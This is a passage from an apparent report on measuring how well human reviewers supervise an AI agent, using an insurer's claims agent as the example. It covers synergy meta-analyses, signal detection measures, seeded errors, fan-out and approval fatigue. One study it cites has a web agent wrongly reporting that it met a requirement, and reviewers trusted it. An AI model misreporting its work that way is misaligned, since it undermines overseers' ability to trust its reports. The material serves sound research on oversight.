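| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
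| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose among fixed options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average effect for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though it differs significantly from the average for decision tasks.

The insurer's claims are decision tasks, and its agent is better than its reviewers. Experiments in both categories had negative average results, so the fast queue resembles the typical experiment more than the careful review does. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the insurer can treat the averages as a reason to run all three arms, not as a prediction of what it will find.

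One experiment in the collection shows why the choice of measure matters. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Augmentation was larger for the hotel reviews (14 points against 9), but people would have done better on that task by always following the AI. Only the bird task showed synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

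The evidence is also narrow. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was positive (g = 0.22), but with four effect sizes it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The meta-analysis is therefore of little use to an insurer that wants its agent to decide storm claims and its adjusters to decide burst-pipe claims.

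### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. The human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than whichever of the human and the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

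The finding on synergy is based on much less data, because only 171 of the effect sizes, or 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The 2024 analysis required all three arms, so both of its averages came from the same experiments. In the 2026 analysis, the augmentation average comes from 451 experiments and the synergy average from 54, and those 54 may be unusual. Removing eight outliers shrank the loss to −0.20, but it remained significant. The intervals from the two analyses overlap widely, so the figures do not show that synergy has become rarer.

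Experiments that divided the labour between human and AI showed more augmentation and synergy than those that did not, a more promising result than in 2024. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because they made many comparisons and the features overlap. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants.

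AI agents did nearly all the work of this meta-analysis. They searched for papers, screened them, read them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a model from another company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked samples of 30 papers themselves but call this a sanity check. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The true gain over humans alone may therefore be smaller than 0.53.

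The criteria allowed any generative AI system, whether or not it could act, so the averages are not specific to agents. They are only indirect evidence for an insurer whose agent can open files and draft payments.

Experiments may also understate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies from the 2024 collection and found tentative evidence that synergy was higher when participants were told whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also received this feedback and with negative synergy when they did not. The insurer could give its reviewers similar feedback by showing them the panel's decisions on some of their claims.

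### How much synergy is possible

A choice between the reviewer's answer and the agent's can be right only if at least one of them is right. Suppose that reviewers working alone would correctly decide 70 of the 100 claims the agent gets wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to follow would then decide 970 claims correctly, 70 more than the agent. The careful reviewers gain 33. If their corrections all come from those 70 claims, they fail to correct the agent on 10 of them and wrongly overrule it on 27 others. In that case, helping them to leave good proposals alone would improve accuracy more than helping them to find bad ones.

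*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a human-agent pair generally cannot outperform the better of the two if the rule for combining their judgments uses only each side's overall accuracy. If a reviewer knows only that the agent is right on 90% of claims and reviewers are right on 85%, the reviewer should follow the agent every time, and the pair then scores exactly 90%. To do better, the reviewer needs some sign in the claim itself that the agent is likely to be wrong.

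Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied this choice with two chess programs. Maia imitated human players, and Leela had learned by playing against itself. Whenever they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their two moves. The score was wins plus half the draws, divided by the 1,000 games played.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
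| Both, with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Both, with a manager trained to know when to trust each player | 0.54 |
| Both, with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

At its deepest setting, the chess engine would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, but it managed the two players worse than a network that relied on knowledge of the players and never saw the recommended moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the engine was too strong for the role because it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game.

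The gains also shrank when one player was much stronger. In the two most unequal of the three mismatched teams, neither the engine nor the trained network achieved synergy, although the simulating manager still did. That manager had exact information about how the opponent would reply, which no real manager could have. The experiment also had no human participants, but it suggests that the insurer's best adjuster may not be the best person to review the agent.

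### Solo ability and the ability to work with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to measure people's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems under both conditions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that someone who is given hard questions does not look less able.

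In a simplified version of such a model, p is the probability of a correct answer, b is the difficulty of the question and a is the ability of the AI. Each person has a solo ability θ and a collaborative ability κ:

alone: ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

with AI: ln(p / (1 − p)) = κ + a − b

In an invented example with a and b set to zero, one reviewer has θ = 2.0 and κ = 2.2, and so decides 88% of claims correctly alone and 90% with the agent. Another has θ = 1.4 and κ = 2.9, and so decides 80% correctly alone and 95% with the agent. An insurer that chose reviewers by their record as adjusters would pick the first, even though the second is more accurate with the agent.

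Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at working out what others know and think, which psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but no better alone. The people with the highest ability had the best results overall, while those with lower ability gained most. Performance rose by 29 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 23 with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because they are measured against people working alone. The gains don't show whether GPT-4o would have done better without the person. Both models are now old, so the gains may differ in size with current ones.

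Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that comparing people's performance with and without AI cannot show whether a gain comes from real collaboration or entirely from copying the AI's answers. They therefore looked at questions that the AI had failed to solve alone. People still improved on these when they worked with the AI, and those who improved most on them also tended to improve most on the questions the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80), a pattern that copying would not produce.

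Riedl and Rosas define synergy as information about the right answer that neither side provides alone. A pair can have synergy and still score below the AI alone, for example if the person solves a few new problems with its help but rejects many of its good answers. The definition is useful for finding out how a pair works, but the insurer needs T − max(H, A) to choose an arrangement.

The insurer could look for similar cases by counting the claims that reviewers alone and the agent alone both get wrong but the pair gets right. It should first run the agent alone several times on those claims, so that it doesn't credit the reviewer for correct answers the agent sometimes reaches by itself.

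Few datasets include results for the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *ChatBench* does, for 396 questions and two language models. In its data, the AI's accuracy on its own did not predict its accuracy with users.

### Measures other than accuracy

The same formulas work for any measure on which higher is better. Kulveit and colleagues propose 13 measures in three groups: how well the team performs the task, how the work affects the person, and how smoothly the person and the agent work together. The last column shows how the insurer might apply them.

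| Group | Measure | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Outcome quality | Share of claims decided correctly |
| Task performance | Efficiency | Minutes and money per claim |
| Task performance | Robustness | Accuracy in a storm week compared with a normal one |
| Task performance | Innovation | New ways to settle unusual claims |
| Outcomes for the person | Satisfaction | Reviewers' ratings of the system |
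| Outcomes for the person | Skill enhancement | Accuracy without the agent, before and after months of using it |
| Outcomes for the person | Cognitive load | Mental effort reported at the end of a shift |
| Outcomes for the person | Trust calibration | Whether reviewers accept right proposals and reject wrong ones |
| Outcomes for the person | Agency | Whether reviewers feel free to overrule the agent |
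| Quality of collaboration | Interaction efficiency | Questions and clicks needed to understand a proposal |
| Quality of collaboration | Shared awareness | Whether the reviewer knows which documents the agent read |
| Quality of collaboration | Adaptability | Whether the agent adjusts when a reviewer explains a mistake |
| Quality of collaboration | Error resilience | Time needed to put a file right after an error |

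Kulveit and colleagues do not expect every test to use all the measures. When an AI recommends and a person decides, as at the insurer, they would prioritize trust calibration, the quality of overrides and agency. When the AI decides and the person supervises, they would look first at the share of errors the person detects and whether the person stays attentive over time. Those two measures would suit the insurer if it chose command by veto.

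Some of these measures are hard to collect on a large scale. Researchers have tested questionnaires for trust and mental effort, but these take people's time. Signals from computer logs are easier to collect but can be ambiguous. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a claim may be skimming, or the claim may be easy.

A change in reviewers' skill also affects the formulas, because it changes H. Suppose that after a year with the agent, reviewers' accuracy without it falls from 85% to 80%, while the pair's accuracy stays at 93.3%. Augmentation then rises from 8.3 to 13.3 points, although customers get no better decisions and reviewers would make more mistakes if the agent broke down. The insurer should keep its original measurement of H and report any later measurement next to it.

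### When cost reverses the ranking

Accuracy counts all errors equally and leaves out review time. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour. A claim takes 15 minutes without the agent, 6 minutes with careful review and 1 minute in the fast queue. Each wrong decision costs the insurer and its customers $100, and the cost of running the agent is small enough to ignore.

A few of the wrong decisions, however, may be severe, such as refusing a valid claim from a family whose house is uninhabitable. Suppose each severe error costs $10,000. The agent alone makes five, reviewers alone make two, and one remains under either kind of review. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 claims, first with every error at $100 and then with the severe ones at $10,000.

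| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Severe ones | Cost of reviewers' time | Total, every error at $100 | Total, severe errors at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 150 | 2 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $49,800 |
| Agent alone | 100 | 5 | $0 | $10,000 | $59,500 |
| Agent with careful review | 67 | 1 | $6,000 | $12,700 | $22,600 |
| Agent in the fast queue | 125 | 1 | $1,000 | $13,500 | $23,400 |

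If every error costs $100, the agent alone is cheapest, although careful review is more accurate. Careful review prevents 33 errors at a cost of $6,000, so it saves money only when the average error costs more than about $182, which is more likely with large claims.

Once severe errors count in full, the agent alone becomes the most expensive arrangement. Even the fast queue, whose synergy on accuracy was negative, is now far cheaper than the agent alone. It makes 25 more mistakes, but reviewers catch four of the five errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. They recommend measures that include the expected cost of different errors.

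The count of severe errors is the weak point of such a calculation. An agent that averages five per 1,000 claims could easily make two or eight in one test, which would move its total by about $30,000 in either direction. Careful and fast review differ by only $800, so one more severe error on either side would determine which comes out cheaper. The insurer therefore needs extra test claims of the kind that can lead to severe errors, and it should weight the results by how often such claims occur in its normal work.

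## Measuring reliance and supervision

The insurer's reviewers improved on the agent's decisions when they had time to check them, but made the decisions worse in the fast queue. The insurer cannot tell why from the combined accuracy of the reviewers and the agent. Reviewers in the fast queue may have stopped looking for mistakes, looked and missed them, or noticed them too late to act. Each problem has a different remedy, so the insurer also has to measure how reviewers respond to the agent and whether their working conditions allow them to supervise it.

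### The four cases of reliance

A proposal can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these responses, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. For the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, the counts are:

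| | Time to check | Fast queue |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposal, accepted | 873 | 855 |
| Right proposal, rejected (under-reliance) | 27 | 45 |
| Wrong proposal, accepted (over-reliance) | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong proposal, rejected | 60 | 20 |

These counts treat every rejection of a wrong proposal as a correction. But a reviewer may reject a wrongful refusal and then pay the wrong amount, so the insurer should also record the final decision.

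The table also doesn't show whether the proposal influenced anyone. A reviewer who accepts a correct proposal might have reached the same decision without it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that researchers cannot separate reliance from what would have happened anyway unless they measure people's performance before and after the advice. To do this, they can record a first decision, show the advice and record a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even then, they cannot infer reliance when the first decision and the advice agree.

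Disagreements are therefore the informative cases. Berger and colleagues examined them across ten datasets of over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Their main failing was ignoring good advice rather than rubber-stamping bad advice. People who have already formed an answer may be reluctant to give it up. A reviewer who sees the agent's proposal first has no answer to defend and might be more likely to accept bad proposals.

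Asking reviewers for a first decision also changes the configuration, because they have to read the file before writing down an answer. The insurer should collect first decisions in a separate trial from the one used to estimate normal performance.

### Telling good proposals from bad ones

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well people detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report them).

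For the insurer, the signal is a wrong proposal. Rejecting a wrong proposal is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Suppose that every proposal arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from claim to claim along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong proposals lies further towards suspicion than the curve for right ones. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

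d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the careful reviewer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.03) is −1.88, so d′ is about 2.1. For the hurried reviewer, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 0.8. A reviewer who rejected right and wrong proposals at the same rate would have a d′ of 0.

| | Time to check | Fast queue |
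|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 60% | 20% |
| Right proposals rejected | 3% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Approval rate | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Rejections that were justified | 69% | 31% |
| Approved proposals that were wrong | 4.4% | 8.6% |

The last two rows show that the queues are not equally well supervised, although their approval rates differ by only 2.2 points. A manager who saw only the approval rates would think the supervision was equally good, and might even prefer the fast queue because it sends back fewer claims. The insurer can estimate the figures in the last two rows by asking a senior adjuster to recheck separate random samples of rejected and approved proposals.

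Sensitivity and response bias need different remedies. Telling hurried reviewers to be stricter lowers their threshold for rejecting proposals but doesn't help them tell good ones from bad. With a d′ of 0.8, they could catch 60% of the wrong proposals only by also rejecting 29% of the right ones, or about 260 claims. More time or a clearer screen might raise d′ itself. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they found errors depended on both the information they received beforehand and how the task presented its information.

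The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong proposal is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the hurried reviewer would do best by approving nearly everything, since nine proposals in ten are right. If accepting a wrong one is ten times as harmful, the reviewer would do best by catching about 70% of the wrong proposals, even at the rate of 39% of right ones rejected. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two problems in a similar way. It calculates how much performance a team loses because people follow advice too often or too rarely, and how much it loses because they cannot tell when to follow it.

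The formula assumes that both bell curves have the same spread, and the insurer cannot confirm this from a single pair of rates. Reviewers may also catch nearly every inflated bill but almost no missing documents. A single d′ would not show this difference, so the insurer should report the hit rate for each type of error.

Researchers differ in what they count as a hit. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice. Reversing the labels leaves d′ unchanged but changes the sign of the usual measure of response bias, so a test report has to state which labels it uses.

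To depend less on reviewers judging the agent's advice, the insurer could also use the independent judgments described earlier, with a second person to settle disagreements. In tests by Berger and colleagues, this method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. An insurer mainly concerned about a few severe errors would have to check whether its adjusters and agent tend to get the same claims wrong.

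### Seeded errors and rare errors

Testers can calculate a hit rate only if they know which proposals are wrong, and in live work nobody knows that until a customer complains. In the planned trial of 300 claims, an agent that is right 90% of the time makes about 30 wrong proposals. If reviewers catch 18 of them, the estimated hit rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

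Seeded errors help with both problems. Testers put proposals they know are wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. The seeds should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because reviewers will catch an absurd proposal more easily than a plausible one. The software must withdraw each seeded claim before any payment or letter goes out. Reviewers should know that the insurer seeds errors, but not which claims contain them.

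People search differently when errors are common, which is a reason not to make half of the test claims wrong, even though the resulting 150 seeds would reduce the margin of error to about 8 points. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% of the images or fewer contain one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

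A more accurate agent could make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people raise their threshold for reporting one, so both hits and false alarms fall. If the careful reviewer's false alarm rate fell from 3% to 1% while their sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) stayed the same, their hit rate would drop from 60% to 42%.

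The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests its task may have been too easy. Reading an insurance claim also differs from scanning an X-ray. The insurer should therefore test with errors about as rare as in its normal work, although this is slow. If seeds make up 2% of the queue, collecting 150 takes 7,500 reviews, or 750 hours at six minutes each. The insurer would probably have to spread this over months of ordinary work.

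Seeding might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. In one series of seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each image. The insurer can rely on seeds to measure its reviewers' attention, but should not assume they improve it.

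### Whether the reviewer is able to supervise

A low hit rate does not show whether the reviewer could have done better under other conditions. According to Richard and colleagues, effective supervision requires a usable understanding of the system's current state, likely next actions and limits, as well as the authority and time to intervene. They leave open how to produce evidence that an agent can be supervised. Such evidence requires a stable baseline for the agent in addition to the studies with human subjects mentioned earlier. If the agent changes between March and May, the trust a reviewer developed in March may no longer be justified. The methods below come mostly from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines.

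**Situation awareness** is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Testers can measure it with freeze probes, in which they stop a simulated shift without warning, hide the screens and ask questions whose answers are in the log. At an insurer that lets payments go out unless a reviewer blocks them, testers might ask the reviewer which claims are due for payment in the next hour, which of these lack a plumber's report, and what the agent will do if nobody steps in. The score is the share of correct answers.

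Freeze probes disrupt the work, and people may start to memorise whatever they expect questions about. They also test memory, so a reviewer who knows where to find the missing report could get a poor score. Testers should vary the timing and questions, and run some shifts without freezes. The method is most useful when one person watches several things at once. For a reviewer who reads one claim at a time, seeded errors probably reveal more.

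**Workload** is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and self-rated performance. The insurer can give it to reviewers after each session in both queues. Low workload is not always a good sign. Richard and colleagues cite research in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but reduced situation awareness and made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

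**Time to notice and intervene** matters most when the agent can act without approval. Suppose testers plant a wrong payment that will go out in 30 minutes. A reviewer who notices it after 22 minutes and needs 10 to check the file will be too late to stop it. The insurer should report the share of planted errors that reviewers stopped in time, because an average response time would leave out the errors nobody noticed. In the remote-supervision studies that Richard and colleagues cite, the time available was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often a stronger one than their experience.

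**Recovery after failure** is how long people need to get the work back to normal. The insurer could switch the agent off for an afternoon during a trial and record how many claims the reviewers decide, how accurately, and when they return to their usual level. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a similar method that compares human and machine behaviour before, during and after a disturbance. It presents such methods as promising but in need of more research and validation.

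### How many agents one person can supervise

The insurer may want each reviewer to supervise several agents. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can supervise fan-out, and they estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it before leaving it alone again.

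fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent spends 24 minutes gathering documents for a complicated claim, and the reviewer then needs 6 minutes to check the proposal, fan-out is 24/6 + 1, or 5 agents. While the reviewer checks one agent's proposal, the other four agents work.

This estimate is a maximum. Five reviews of 6 minutes fill the 30-minute cycle, so the reviewer has no spare time. If two agents finish together, one has to wait, and if a review takes 15 minutes, every other agent falls behind. The formula also leaves out the time the reviewer needs to remember where they left off. If that takes 2 minutes, each interaction lasts 8 minutes and fan-out falls to 4.

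Language-model agents cause further problems for the formula, which assumes that the person knows how long an agent can safely work alone. An agent that misreads the policy in its second minute may work for another 22 minutes and then present a fluent proposal, giving the reviewer no signal to step in earlier. Neglect time also varies from claim to claim, because two runs can take quite different steps. Several agents that use the same model or price list can also fail together, when the reviewer has no time to spare.

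The formula can give a higher fan-out when supervision is worse. If the reviewer spends 1 minute on each proposal instead of 6, fan-out rises from 5 agents to 25, but a reviewer with about a minute per claim catches only 20% of the errors. The insurer should use fan-out to choose how many agents per reviewer to test. It can then measure the hit rate with, for example, two, three and five agents per reviewer, and set the span of supervision at the point where the rate begins to fall.

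### Complacency and being out of the loop

Researchers studied these problems in aircraft, control rooms and other automated workplaces long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, with worse performance as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one study the paper cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

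Time on task also matters. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within 30 minutes of monotonous work. The insurer's shifts last up to four hours, so a half-hour trial could easily miss the decline. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in many of these experiments the signal disappears after a moment, whereas a medical image remains until the reader moves on. A claim also stays on the screen, so reviewers' performance may decline less than those figures suggest, at least until they have to rush to keep up with the queue.

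People who supervise automation may also become worse at detecting its errors and taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Richard and colleagues explain that people monitoring a system take in information more passively and need time to work out what it was doing. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* says the effect is still difficult to quantify after decades of research.

### Experiments with people who supervise agents

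In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of supervision with a coding agent. The agent gave each of the 36 participants six short Python programs. Two were correct, two had a defect that made them fail the visible checks, and two had a silent defect but passed the checks. The researchers told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and varied the order of the three program types between participants.

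Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap is probably the time needed to fix the defect.

Advanced programmers found defects in 57% of their tasks, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The insurer should therefore not assume that a reviewer who has used the agent for a year is good at catching its mistakes.

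A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, and the programs differed greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The insurer could test how long the extra care lasts by seeding errors at different distances from an obvious mistake.

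The study also shows which signals can stand in for a hit rate. Gaze, heart rate, typing speed and mouse movement did not reliably distinguish people who found a defect from those who missed it. Participants who found the defect spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. An insurer that counted clicks as a sign of diligence could therefore reward the wrong reviewers. Self-ratings of thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when the researchers compared each rating with that person's usual level.

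In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who check a web-browsing agent. The researchers designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with an ordinary log of the agent's steps. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

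Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. When participants found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

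Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. The interface also showed a green tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, which may have added to their confidence. The study had only 12 participants, so it cannot establish small effects, but it gives the insurer a reason not to judge a new screen by speed and reviewers' opinions, because both could improve while the hit rate stays the same.

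In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Measuring only approvals and rejections would miss some of this supervision. For example, it would not capture an insurer's decision to remove an agent's ability to send payments, even though this prevents errors that a reviewer would otherwise need to catch.

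### Approvals in everyday use

For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission before each command or file change unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason as the insurer's approval rate, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users may also have rejected some plans because they wanted something else, not because they caught an error. But the gap suggests that people give more thought to one substantial decision than to a long series of small ones.

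Anthropic also ran a seeded test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of the 143 that testers rejected.

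These results support a product that Anthropic was launching, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Anthropic does not say how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in this experiment, so readers cannot calculate d′ for either, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The fall during long sessions may partly reflect differences between people who received many requests and those who received few.

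The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the analysis, reports that this share rises to over 40% with experience. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose as they gained experience, from 5% to 9%. Some users therefore seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift to automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

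Interruptions suggest that users are paying some attention, but the data do not show how many mistakes those users stopped or missed. The insurer would learn more by counting interruptions on seeded claims.

### How much protection a required check gives

Requiring a person's approval offers some protection because it holds the payment until somebody has had a chance to look, and some people find errors that would otherwise have gone through. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

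Anthropic's 13.6% shows how weak the same kind of check can become. The results may differ because participants in the other two studies had to judge finished work, while permission requests kept interrupting Anthropic's testers during a coding task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention. The insurer's reviewers have no other task, which should help, but a fast queue of mostly correct proposals could make them inattentive too.

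A required check should therefore get credit only for the errors that people catch under normal working conditions. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly defines effective human oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). That is harder to test than whether a reviewer is present. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with people, which take far more resources. A checklist could confirm that the insurer's reviewers have training, authority and a button for rejecting proposals. Both of the insurer's queues would pass, although reviewers catch three times as many errors in one as in the other.

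A check can do harm if people rely on it without knowing how well it works. The head of claims might accept a less accurate agent because a person approves every proposal, without knowing that the person catches only one error in five.

If the insurer finds that its reviewers have stopped checking, asking them to approve more claims is unlikely to help. It could let small, routine payments go through, with only a random sample reviewed, and give reviewers more time for refusals and large claims. Similarly, Anthropic turned its classifier on by default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The insurer would need to test its new configuration separately, because reviewers would see fewer but harder claims, with more errors among them, and their old hit rate would no longer apply.

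## Turning a single-model test into a configuration test

The insurer tested its agent alone on 1,000 closed claims, each with a panel's decision. It can use the same claims to test the agent and the reviewers together, in five steps.

1. Keep the claims and the panel's decisions. If the insurer changed the claims as well, it could not tell whether a new score came from the people or from easier cases.
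2. Give each side only the information and powers it would have at work. The agent can search the policy database and draft a payment. The reviewer can phone the claimant, knows the local contractors, and is the only one who can approve.
3. Add the interaction, which means the real screen, the usual time limit and any way the reviewer has of questioning the agent.
4. Score the final decision against the panel's, as in the agent's own test, and keep a record of the messages and clicks that led to it.
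5. Keep the solo runs of the agent and the reviewers as baselines, so that the insurer can calculate augmentation and synergy. The reviewers who decide a claim alone should not be the ones who later see it with the agent.

The second step is easy to overlook because a single-model test usually puts every relevant fact into the prompt. In a claims office, some facts are in the database and others are known only to staff, so the agent has two solo scores. Suppose it decides 96% of claims correctly when testers give it everything, including what the claimant said on the phone, and 90% when it has only the records it can access. Together with a careful reviewer, it gets 93.3% right. The insurer should calculate synergy from the 90%, because an agent working alone would have only those records. The 96% is still useful because it shows that better communication between the agent and the reviewer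 might add a few points.

### Exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* is a simple example of such a conversion. It uses questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers gave each question to a person, who had to chat with a language model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, before answering. In the main study, 650 online workers answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. On the chatbot questions, some wrote down their own answer first, while others went straight to the chatbot.

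The format of the solo test affected how closely the model's accuracy matched that of people using it. The average difference was 21 percentage points when the model had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and 10 points when it could answer freely. The insurer's solo run should therefore let the agent write its normal proposal instead of choosing "pay" or "refuse" from a list.

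Adding people also narrowed the gap between the models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when each was tested alone, but by 9 points with people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points with people who answered before consulting it. A buyer who saw only the model-alone scores might pay for an advantage that mostly disappears when people use the model.

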